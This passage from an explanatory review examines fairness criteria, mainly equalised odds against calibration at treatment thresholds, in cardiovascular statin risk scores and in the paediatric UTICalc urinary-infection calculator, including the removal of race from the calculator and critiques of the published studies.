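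To find out where those few gains came from, Pfohl and colleagues recalculated net benefit after correcting the threshold for each model's miscalibration. For example, if people with a score of 9% have an actual risk of 7.5%, a risk threshold of 7.5% becomes a score threshold of 9%. After this correction, none of the alternatives beat the standard method in any group. The gains had come from better calibration near the threshold, which a clinic could have achieved by recalibrating the standard model.

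A second experiment penalised violations of equalised odds (equal true-positive and false-positive rates). Without a penalty, both rates were highest in Black people and lowest in Asian people, the same order as the groups' actual risks. A small penalty did no harm and improved calibration, because the original model had slightly overestimated risk in every group. As the penalty grew, the error rates converged, but the scores also clustered around the average risk. The model then overestimated risk for low-risk people and underestimated it for high-risk people, and net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group.

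That loss came mostly from miscalibration and less from poorer ranking. Correcting the thresholds recovered most of it, but error rates then differed between groups about as much as they had without any penalty, or more. So strong penalties had equalised error rates largely by causing people to be treated at the wrong levels of risk.

The study is good evidence against these training methods for this use, since it covers many groups, two thresholds and millions of people, but it doesn't show that the standard method is fair. All the models learned from the same claims data, so comparing them cannot reveal label bias, which would arise if, for instance, doctors missed more heart attacks in one group. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend checking calibration against a less biased outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The standard model also had race, ethnicity and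 sex among its predictors, which helped it fit each group.

### Equalised odds at the guideline's thresholds

Foryciarz and colleagues asked more narrowly whether a score of 7.5% or 20% still matches the risk the guideline assumes. They used a much smaller dataset of 25,619 people from six American cohort studies. They trained a standard model, recalibrated it separately for four groups (Black women, Black men, all other women and all other men), and trained other models with a penalty for unequal error rates at the two thresholds. They estimated the actual risk of people whose score was at each threshold. Their measure, threshold calibration error, is the threshold minus that risk, so a positive error means the model overestimates risk.

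| Model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Equalised odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

These figures are for all groups together. The equalised-odds model did bring the groups' false-positive rates closer at the 7.5% threshold, cutting their standard deviation from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. Its AUROC was 0.822, against 0.827 for the standard model, so it ranked patients almost as well. But it would give a patient with a true risk of 30% a score below 20%, too low for the high-intensity statin recommendation, and a patient with a true risk of 5% a score above 7.5%. The 43.6% figure has a 95% interval of about 33% to 54%, so even the lower end is well above 20%.

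Recalibrating by group made the scores more accurate at the 7.5% threshold but worsened fairness as equalised odds defines it. The standard deviation of the groups' false-negative rates (the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses) rose from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at error rates would have concluded that recalibration had made the model less fair.

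Recalibration did not improve the estimates for every group. Among Black men with a score of 20%, the standard model overestimated risk by 3.3 percentage points, while the recalibrated model underestimated it by 7.1. The intervals around both errors include zero, and only 2,562 people were available to recalibrate the model for all four groups, so recalibration may have fitted noise. Foryciarz and colleagues therefore advise against recalibrating automatically when a model is already acceptable at the threshold.

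They also tested a revised version of the Pooled Cohort Equations. Its average error at the 7.5% threshold was zero, but the standard deviation of the errors between groups was 1.8 points, compared with 0.4 for the standard model. Neither an overall figure nor an average across all scores would have revealed this variation, so a clinic needs the calibration of each group at each threshold.

### How the conclusion has held up

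Guideline Central reports that PREVENT, the successor to the equations that Foryciarz and colleagues tested, ranks patients about as well as the older equations but is much better calibrated, overall and in every demographic group. This fits the advice in both the Pfohl and Foryciarz studies that developers put calibration first.

Matos and colleagues partly agree. They note that many researchers prefer probability-based measures for clinical models because thresholds can differ between groups and clinics, and equalised odds is not among the three measures they recommend. But their review appraises arguments and does not repeat the experiments. Researchers also still use equalised odds, which was the main fairness measure in the 2025 study of glaucoma surgery.

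Coots and colleagues found that leaving race out of a cardiovascular model changed only 2% of statin recommendations. This is consistent with the finding that calibration at the threshold matters, but it suggests that correcting a moderate error can bring little benefit when treatment is available to everyone who would gain from it.

Zhang and colleagues raise the harder problem of choosing which groups to check. After they recalibrated the older equations by race and sex, participants who were unemployed or had low education or income still had a higher risk of cardiovascular disease than the score predicted, particularly if they were Black. Scores that are right on average for Black women can therefore be too low for poor Black women and too high for richer ones. Adding any one of these factors to the equations barely changed their accuracy, but adding many together improved it modestly.

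### One threshold or several

The argument for a common threshold needs only a line of algebra. Suppose a statin lowers risk by a proportion r, and its side effects and inconvenience are as bad as h events per person treated. Treating someone with risk p prevents rp events on average, so it is worthwhile when

p > h / r.

The patient's group does not appear in this formula. If r and h are the same for everyone and the scores are calibrated in each group, the same threshold gives every group its highest net benefit. A shared threshold also gives two people with the same estimated risk the same recommendation, which many people would consider fair wherever the threshold is set.

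Using different thresholds to equalise true-positive rates would lose some of that benefit. In a hypothetical clinic, 900 of 1,000 women have a risk of 3% and the other 100 have a risk of 8%, while 1,000 men are split evenly between the two risks. A 5% threshold flags 8 of the 35 women who will have an event (23%) and 40 of the 55 men (73%). To reduce the gap by flagging more of these women, the clinic would have to treat women with a 3% risk while leaving men with the same risk untreated. If r is 27.5% and 5% is the right threshold, treating 1,000 women with a 3% risk would prevent about eight events and do harm equivalent to 14 events.

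Separate thresholds can be justified when the scores are wrong and nobody can correct them. If a model overstates a group's risk by a third, raising that group's threshold from 5% to 6.7% restores treatment at a true risk of 5%, so the threshold on true risk is the same for every group. This corrects the recommendation, but doctors would still give patients the wrong number, so recalibration is better for a score that they discuss with patients.

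The stronger case is that r or h differs between groups. Pfohl and colleagues' own estimate of r shows how this can happen. They assume that a moderate-intensity statin lowers LDL cholesterol by 43%, and that each reduction of 1 mmol/L lowers risk by 22%. With the average starting level of 3.01 mmol/L, this gives

r = 1 − (1 − 0.22)^(3.01 × 0.43) = 27.5%.

People who start with more LDL cholesterol have more to lose, so the same drug lowers their risk by a larger proportion. If 5% is the right threshold at the average level and the harm is the same for everyone, the thresholds should be:

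| LDL cholesterol before treatment | Reduction in risk | Right threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mmol/L | 19% | 7.1% |
| 3.0 mmol/L | 27.5% | 5.0% |
| 4.5 mmol/L | 38% | 3.6% |

The 2026 guideline already departs from a single threshold in this direction. Under it, a statin is reasonable for people with a ten-year risk below 3% if their LDL cholesterol is 160 to 189 mg/dL (4.1 to 4.9 mmol/L). Khan and Eaton add that people aged 40 or over with diabetes, HIV or chronic kidney disease of stage 3 or higher have benefited from treatment at lower levels of risk. Another exception covers people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is at least 10%. The ten-year score leaves out much of what a statin could prevent in this group, so a common ten-year threshold would undervalue their treatment.

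These exceptions rest on medical facts about the patient or on the patient's age. Justifying a separate threshold for a racial group would require evidence that statins work differently, or do more harm, in that group at the same risk. Pfohl and colleagues call equal benefit a strong assumption and don't test it. Even if average benefit differed by race, cholesterol levels or other illnesses might explain the difference, and a doctor can check those directly.

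The European Society of Cardiology's *2025 focused update dyslipidaemias* (2025) uses a different risk score, SCORE2, and has doctors consider further risk factors when a patient is close to a treatment threshold. Medicom, which reports on medical conferences, lists high-risk ethnicity and social deprivation among these factors. If SCORE2 underestimates risk in a deprived group, considering deprivation corrects the estimate, and the threshold stays the same for everyone. But the same adjustment effectively lowers the threshold for that group if the score is already accurate for its members. To tell which is happening, a doctor needs to know how well the score is calibrated in that group.

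Calibration depends on which patients are counted as having had an event. When Zhang and colleagues also counted heart attacks that Kaiser Permanente had recorded as a secondary diagnosis, the largest overestimate fell from 125% to 106%. If records are more complete for some groups than others, using the same score threshold for everyone will again mean that treatment starts at different true risks in different groups.

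Patients also differ within every group. Someone who minds taking a daily pill twice as much as the guideline assumes has twice the h, and so a personal threshold of 10% instead of 5%. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that their analysis could account for individual preferences. A doctor can already do so in conversation, starting from the guideline's threshold, but only if the patient's score is accurate at both 5% and 10%.

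## Urinary infection in young children: a calculator that recommends at 2% and 5%

When a baby arrives at an emergency department with a high fever and no obvious cause, the doctor has to decide during the visit whether to test for a urinary tract infection. Up to 7% of children who come in with a fever have one, according to *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department* (Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues, 2026). An untreated infection can damage the kidneys. But a baby can't produce a urine sample on request, so staff often have to pass a catheter, a thin tube, into the bladder. "You have to hold the baby down, the baby's crying," the paediatrician Nader Shaikh says in *How scientists are subtracting race from medical risk calculators* (Madhusoodanan, 2021).

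Shaikh and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh developed UTICalc to spare babies unnecessary catheters. A clinical model first estimates the risk of infection from facts such as age and temperature, and UTICalc recommends a catheter if the risk is 2% or more. A second model adds the results of the urine test, and UTICalc recommends antibiotics if the updated risk is 5% or more. Under the usual conversion of thresholds to odds, the 2% threshold means accepting up to 49 unnecessary catheters for each infection found, and the 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary courses of antibiotics for each necessary one.

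This is a simple form of decision support, although the University of Pittsburgh's *UTICalc Version 3.0* also displays the probability and describes the tool as an aid to professional judgement. Since 2023, the advice on catheters has had three bands, which Kinlin and colleagues describe as testing above 5%, not testing below 2%, and a shared decision with the family in between. They applied the current version to 2,561 children at two Canadian hospitals. Their figures imply that about 990 children (39%) were in the middle band, of whom 16 (1.6%) had an infection, and that the calculator gave a firm recommendation for the other 61%.

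### How race entered the calculator and left it

A 2011 guideline from the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) listed race among the risk factors for urinary infection. The editorial *Race and Urinary Tract Infections in Young Children With Fever* (2022) traces the list to two studies and explains that UTICalc made the list easy for doctors to apply.

| Version | Clinical predictors |
|---|---|
| 1 (2018) | Age under 12 months, sex and circumcision, temperature, another source of fever, race (Black or not) |
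| 2 (2020) | The same, with an alert when race alone decided the recommendation |
| 3 (2022) | Race removed; previous urinary infection and fever of 48 hours or more added |

The calculator could give opposite advice for two children with the same symptoms but different races. MDedge describes a case in which the tool recommended a test if the doctor chose "White" but not "Black". The race category was also crude, since a child counted as Black if "fully or partially" so, according to the list of questions in ACEP Now (2019). In May 2021, the AAP retired its guideline because of "improper use of race".

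Urinary infections appear to be rarer in Black children. *Reassessment of the Role of Race in Calculating the Risk* (2022), the review behind version 3, pooled 11 studies and found that the odds of infection were 2.44 times as high in other children. In the studies with the least risk of bias, they were 4.84 times as high. The reviewers still replaced race, and the new model had similar accuracy, with a true-positive rate of 96% and a false-positive rate of 65% in the training data. Clay Smith, who summarised the review for the website JournalFeed, reports that the reviewers expected the change to lead to 18% more testing of Black children but no more infections found.

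### Better error rates, worse calibration

An odds ratio of 2.44 can move many children across a 2% threshold. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Black children and 1,000 other children with the same symptoms, 1.5% of the Black children and 3.6% of the others might have an infection.

| | Score, Black | Score, others | True-positive rate, Black | True-positive rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with race | 1.5% | 3.6% | 0% | 100% |
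| Model without race | 2.55% | 2.55% | 100% | 100% |

Removing race achieves equal opportunity, but the model is no longer calibrated within groups, because the same score now corresponds to a lower risk in Black children than in others. The model without race finds 15 infections among the Black children but leads to 985 needless catheters. A 2% threshold implies that finding one infection justifies at most 49 needless catheters, so 15 infections justify only 735. Someone who thinks a missed infection is worse than the threshold implies could still prefer the model without race.

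The real third version should do better than this, because the two new predictors may carry some of the information that race did. Anderson, Shaikh and Visweswaran (2024), in *Measuring and Reducing Racial Bias in a Pediatric Urinary Tract Infection Model*, compared the versions with and without race, along with three new models designed to be fairer. They found that fairness could not improve on every measure at once, and that a change could make the model racially fairer but less accurate overall. In the example above, too, error rates and calibration lead to opposite conclusions about the same change.

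Smith, Kshetrapal and colleagues (2023), in *External Validation of the UTICalc with and Without Race*, tested both versions at another hospital, on 185 children with an infection and 197 without. Version 1 missed 12 infections, 10 of them in Black children. Version 3 missed 6, including 2 in Black children, so misses in other children rose from 2 to 4. Despite this shift, overall AUROC hardly changed (0.734 and 0.738). Because nearly half of the children had an infection, the study gives little indication of how many extra catheterizations an ordinary emergency department would need to get the same result.

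Kinlin and colleagues studied a more typical population. Version 3's scores implied about 132 infections, but 111 occurred. The researchers call this underprediction, although the scores were too high on average. They give no results by race, so we don't know whether the scores were too high mainly for Black children, as the example would suggest.

In a later experiment, *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025), Anderson and Visweswaran retrained four kinds of model on the UTICalc data with a constraint for equalised odds. The largest gap in error rates fell from between 0.29 and 0.54 to between 0.03 and 0.16, but accuracy fell in all four models. The neural network's true-positive rate dropped from 53% to 1%, and a model that flags almost nobody has almost equal error rates across groups. The experiment used a threshold of 50%, so it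 is evidence about the training method and not about UTICalc at 2%.

Anderson and Visweswaran argue that a screening tool should above all have equal true-positive rates across groups, because its purpose is to avoid missing disease. They reject equal flag rates, arguing that infection rates differ between groups, but they say the rate is higher in Black children, which contradicts the 2022 review. When a positive result leads to an invasive procedure, they also suggest comparing the share of flagged patients in each group who have the disease. UTICalc's first recommendation is an invasive procedure, so this comparison deserves more weight here than they give it.

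### A decision tree with prices

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, ask whether the fairer error rates of version 3 led to fairer results for children. They used 292 children from the calculator's test data, of whom 112 were Black. To get from a score to a result, they built a decision tree, which works as follows:

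1. The doctor either uses a catheter or does not. Without one, the child gets no antibiotics, and the chance of an untreated infection is the UTICalc score.
2. With a catheter, the urine test is positive or negative. The doctor has to choose before seeing the urine, so Anderson and colleagues trained a neural network to generate plausible urine results from a child's other characteristics. They averaged the second model's predictions over 1,000 of these.
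3. The test result changes the risk of infection, and the doctor decides whether to give antibiotics.
4. The antibiotics fail in 10% of infections.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. With C for the child's clinical characteristics,

P(infection | positive test, C) = P(positive test | infection, C) × P(infection | C) / P(positive test | C).

Suppose a child has a 4% risk, and the test is positive in 96% of infected children and 7% of healthy ones. A positive result raises the risk to 36%, and a negative result lowers it to 0.2%.

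Each path through the tree ends in a bill. A simple emergency visit costs $900, a visit with a catheter costs $1,300 plus $23.67 for the procedure, and antibiotics cost $4. A child whose infection persists comes back for another $900 visit. Anderson and colleagues then convert each bill into a utility from 0 to 1:

utility = 1 − [(cost − k)² − min] / (max − min),

where min and max are the smallest and largest values of (cost − k)². They set k at $1,117.50, which they report makes the tree indifferent about a catheter at a risk of 2%. The published prices give these utilities:

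| Path | Bill | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No catheter, no infection | $900 | 0.996 |
| No catheter, infection | $1,804 | 0.64 |
| Catheter, no infection, no antibiotics | $1,324 | 1.00 |
| Catheter, infection, antibiotics work | $1,328 | 0.999 |
| Catheter, infection, no antibiotics | $2,228 | 0.01 |
| Catheter, infection, antibiotics fail | $2,232 | 0.00 |

With the published prices and k, a healthy child scores higher with a needless catheter than without one, so a catheter would be the best choice at every level of risk. Lowering k by about $10 would move the threshold back to 2%, so the published prices or k probably contain a small error.

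Even with that correction, a needless catheter would lower the value of a healthy child's outcome by only about 0.004. This figure follows from the threshold, which treats finding one infection as worth 49 needless catheters, and depends little on what hospitals charge. The ranking of the bad outcomes is harder to defend. An infection that nobody looked for gets 0.64, while one that a doctor found and treated without success gets zero. This is because the second child's bill is higher, though neither bill includes kidney damage.

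### Fairer predictions, similar utilities

The expected utility of a decision is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Anderson and colleagues define expected-utility parity as equal average expected utility for Black children and other children, and they report the gap as the average for other children minus the average for Black children.

| | Version 1 | Version 3 | Change | P value |
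|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in true-positive rates | 0.4383 | 0.1414 | 0.2969 smaller | below 0.0001 |
| Catheter recommended | 58.6% | 56.2% | −2.4 points | 0.65 |
| Expected utility | 0.9504 | 0.9499 | −0.0005 | 0.54 |
| Gap in expected utility | −0.0151 | −0.0068 | +0.0083 | 0.44 |

Equal opportunity improved greatly, but neither expected utility nor the gap between groups changed significantly. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the fairness of predictions can diverge from the fairness of outcomes, and that making the predictions fairer did not make the outcomes fairer. They left out version 2, which later versions had replaced.

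The overall rate of recommended catheters also barely changed, yet more than a quarter of the children received a different recommendation:

| Change from version 1 to version 3 | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter newly recommended | 27 | 8 |
| Catheter no longer recommended | 7 | 35 |
| No change | 78 | 137 |
| Net change | +20 of 112 | −27 of 180 |

The flag rate rose by 18 percentage points among Black children and fell by 15 points among other children. A hospital that counted only the total would see seven fewer recommended catheters and might conclude that little had changed. Anderson and colleagues do not report how many of the 27 newly flagged children had an infection, so it is unclear from the counts alone whether the change was good for Black children.

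### Does the conclusion hold?

The study's "outcome-based" fairness measure, expected-utility parity, is calculated without recorded outcomes, so in the usual terminology it is outcome-free. The probability of infection in each child's expected utility comes from UTICalc itself. A useless model that gave every child a risk of zero would therefore have a calculated expected utility close to 1, higher than that of either version of UTICalc.

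The gap is negative, which means that Black children had the higher expected utility. This is because version 1 gave them lower estimated risks, and a child with a lower estimated risk has a better expected result. Version 3 no longer uses race, so the two groups' estimated risks, and therefore their expected utilities, should move closer together even if nothing changed for any child.

Catheters hardly affect expected-utility parity. Even if all 20 of the net additional catheters for Black children were needless, they would lower the group's average utility by only about 0.0007, so most of the 0.0083 change in the gap must come from the new risk estimates. Expected-utility parity is therefore a poor way to find out whether one group bears more of the burden of testing. Coots and colleagues also found small changes in net benefit when a model changed few recommendations. UTICalc changed many,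 and the effect of the catheters is small here largely because avoiding one is given a low value.

The statistics are also a problem. The gap in expected utility shrank by more than half, and a nonsignificant change doesn't show that the gap stayed the same. If the P value of 0.44 is right, a rough 95% interval for the change runs from −0.013 to 0.029, so the gap could have widened or closed completely. But Anderson and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 0.0027 for this change, which would put it three standard deviations from zero and normally give a P value of about 0.002. For the change in true-positive rates, the reported standard deviation is half of the change itself, which would normally give a P value of about 0.05, but they report one below 0.0001. The study's main contrast depends on these P values, and P values calculated from the reported standard deviations would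 almost reverse it.

The sample is small for either comparison. The gap in true-positive rates under version 1 has a standard deviation of 0.34, about what two or three infected Black children per resample would produce. Anderson and colleagues drew resamples of 100 from the 292 children, which exaggerates the uncertainty by a factor of about 1.7 and makes real changes harder to detect. The size of the improvement in equal opportunity is very uncertain, but the improvement is still believable because Smith and colleagues found a change in the same direction at a different hospital.

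Anderson and colleagues acknowledge several of the tree's simplifications. It assumes that doctors maximise expected utility, which they do not do in practice, and it does not send a child who returns with an infection through the tree again. They also note that people may disagree about utilities, which can be difficult to measure. They removed the option of giving antibiotics without a test because it came out best under every utility function they tried. Utilities that favour treating babies without testing them leave out something that doctors care about, such as antibiotic resistance.

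They recognise that expected utilities mean little if the probabilities are wrong. They compared expected calibration error between the groups and repeated the analysis after recalibrating the scores, which left the difference in overall expected utility at −0.0004. This is reassuring about the overall average, but the main worry about removing race is that version 3 overestimates risk in Black children and underestimates it in others. Expected calibration error cannot settle this because it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. A calibration plot for each group, concentrated on scores near 2% and 5%, could show whether the worry is justified.

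### Equal predictions, equal decisions and equal outcomes

The general point of the preprint survives these problems, because a fair recommendation can still lead to unfair care. Imagine two groups, each with 100 infected children:

| | Group G | Group H |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the calculator | 90 | 90 |
| Tested and treated by a doctor | 90 | 80 |
| Cured by the first antibiotics | 81 | 64 |

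The predictions satisfy equal opportunity. The decisions are unequal because doctors follow the recommendation less often in group H, and the outcomes are even more unequal because resistance to the antibiotics is twice as common in that group. Retraining the calculator to flag more children in group H might increase the number cured in that group, but it would not address either cause.

Doctors often depart from what UTICalc would recommend. In the Canadian study, where one hospital did not normally use the calculator and practice at the other varied, doctors tested 1,157 children and missed two infections. A 2% threshold would have meant about 1,720 tests and four missed infections, and a 5% threshold 731 tests and 20 missed infections. Kinlin and colleagues attribute the doctors' success to the expertise of specialist children's hospitals and expect the calculator to be more useful to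 clinicians with less experience of treating children. Removing race could therefore have different effects at hospitals that use the same version, because doctors may follow the recommendation at one and overrule it at another.

A hospital would need to record which children in each group actually had a catheter in order to compare decisions. Comparing outcomes would also require following up the children it did not test. Kinlin and colleagues did this by questionnaire and telephone, and reached the families of 78% of the untested children. Only 111 of the 2,561 children in their study had an infection, so comparing missed infections between racial groups would require a much larger study.
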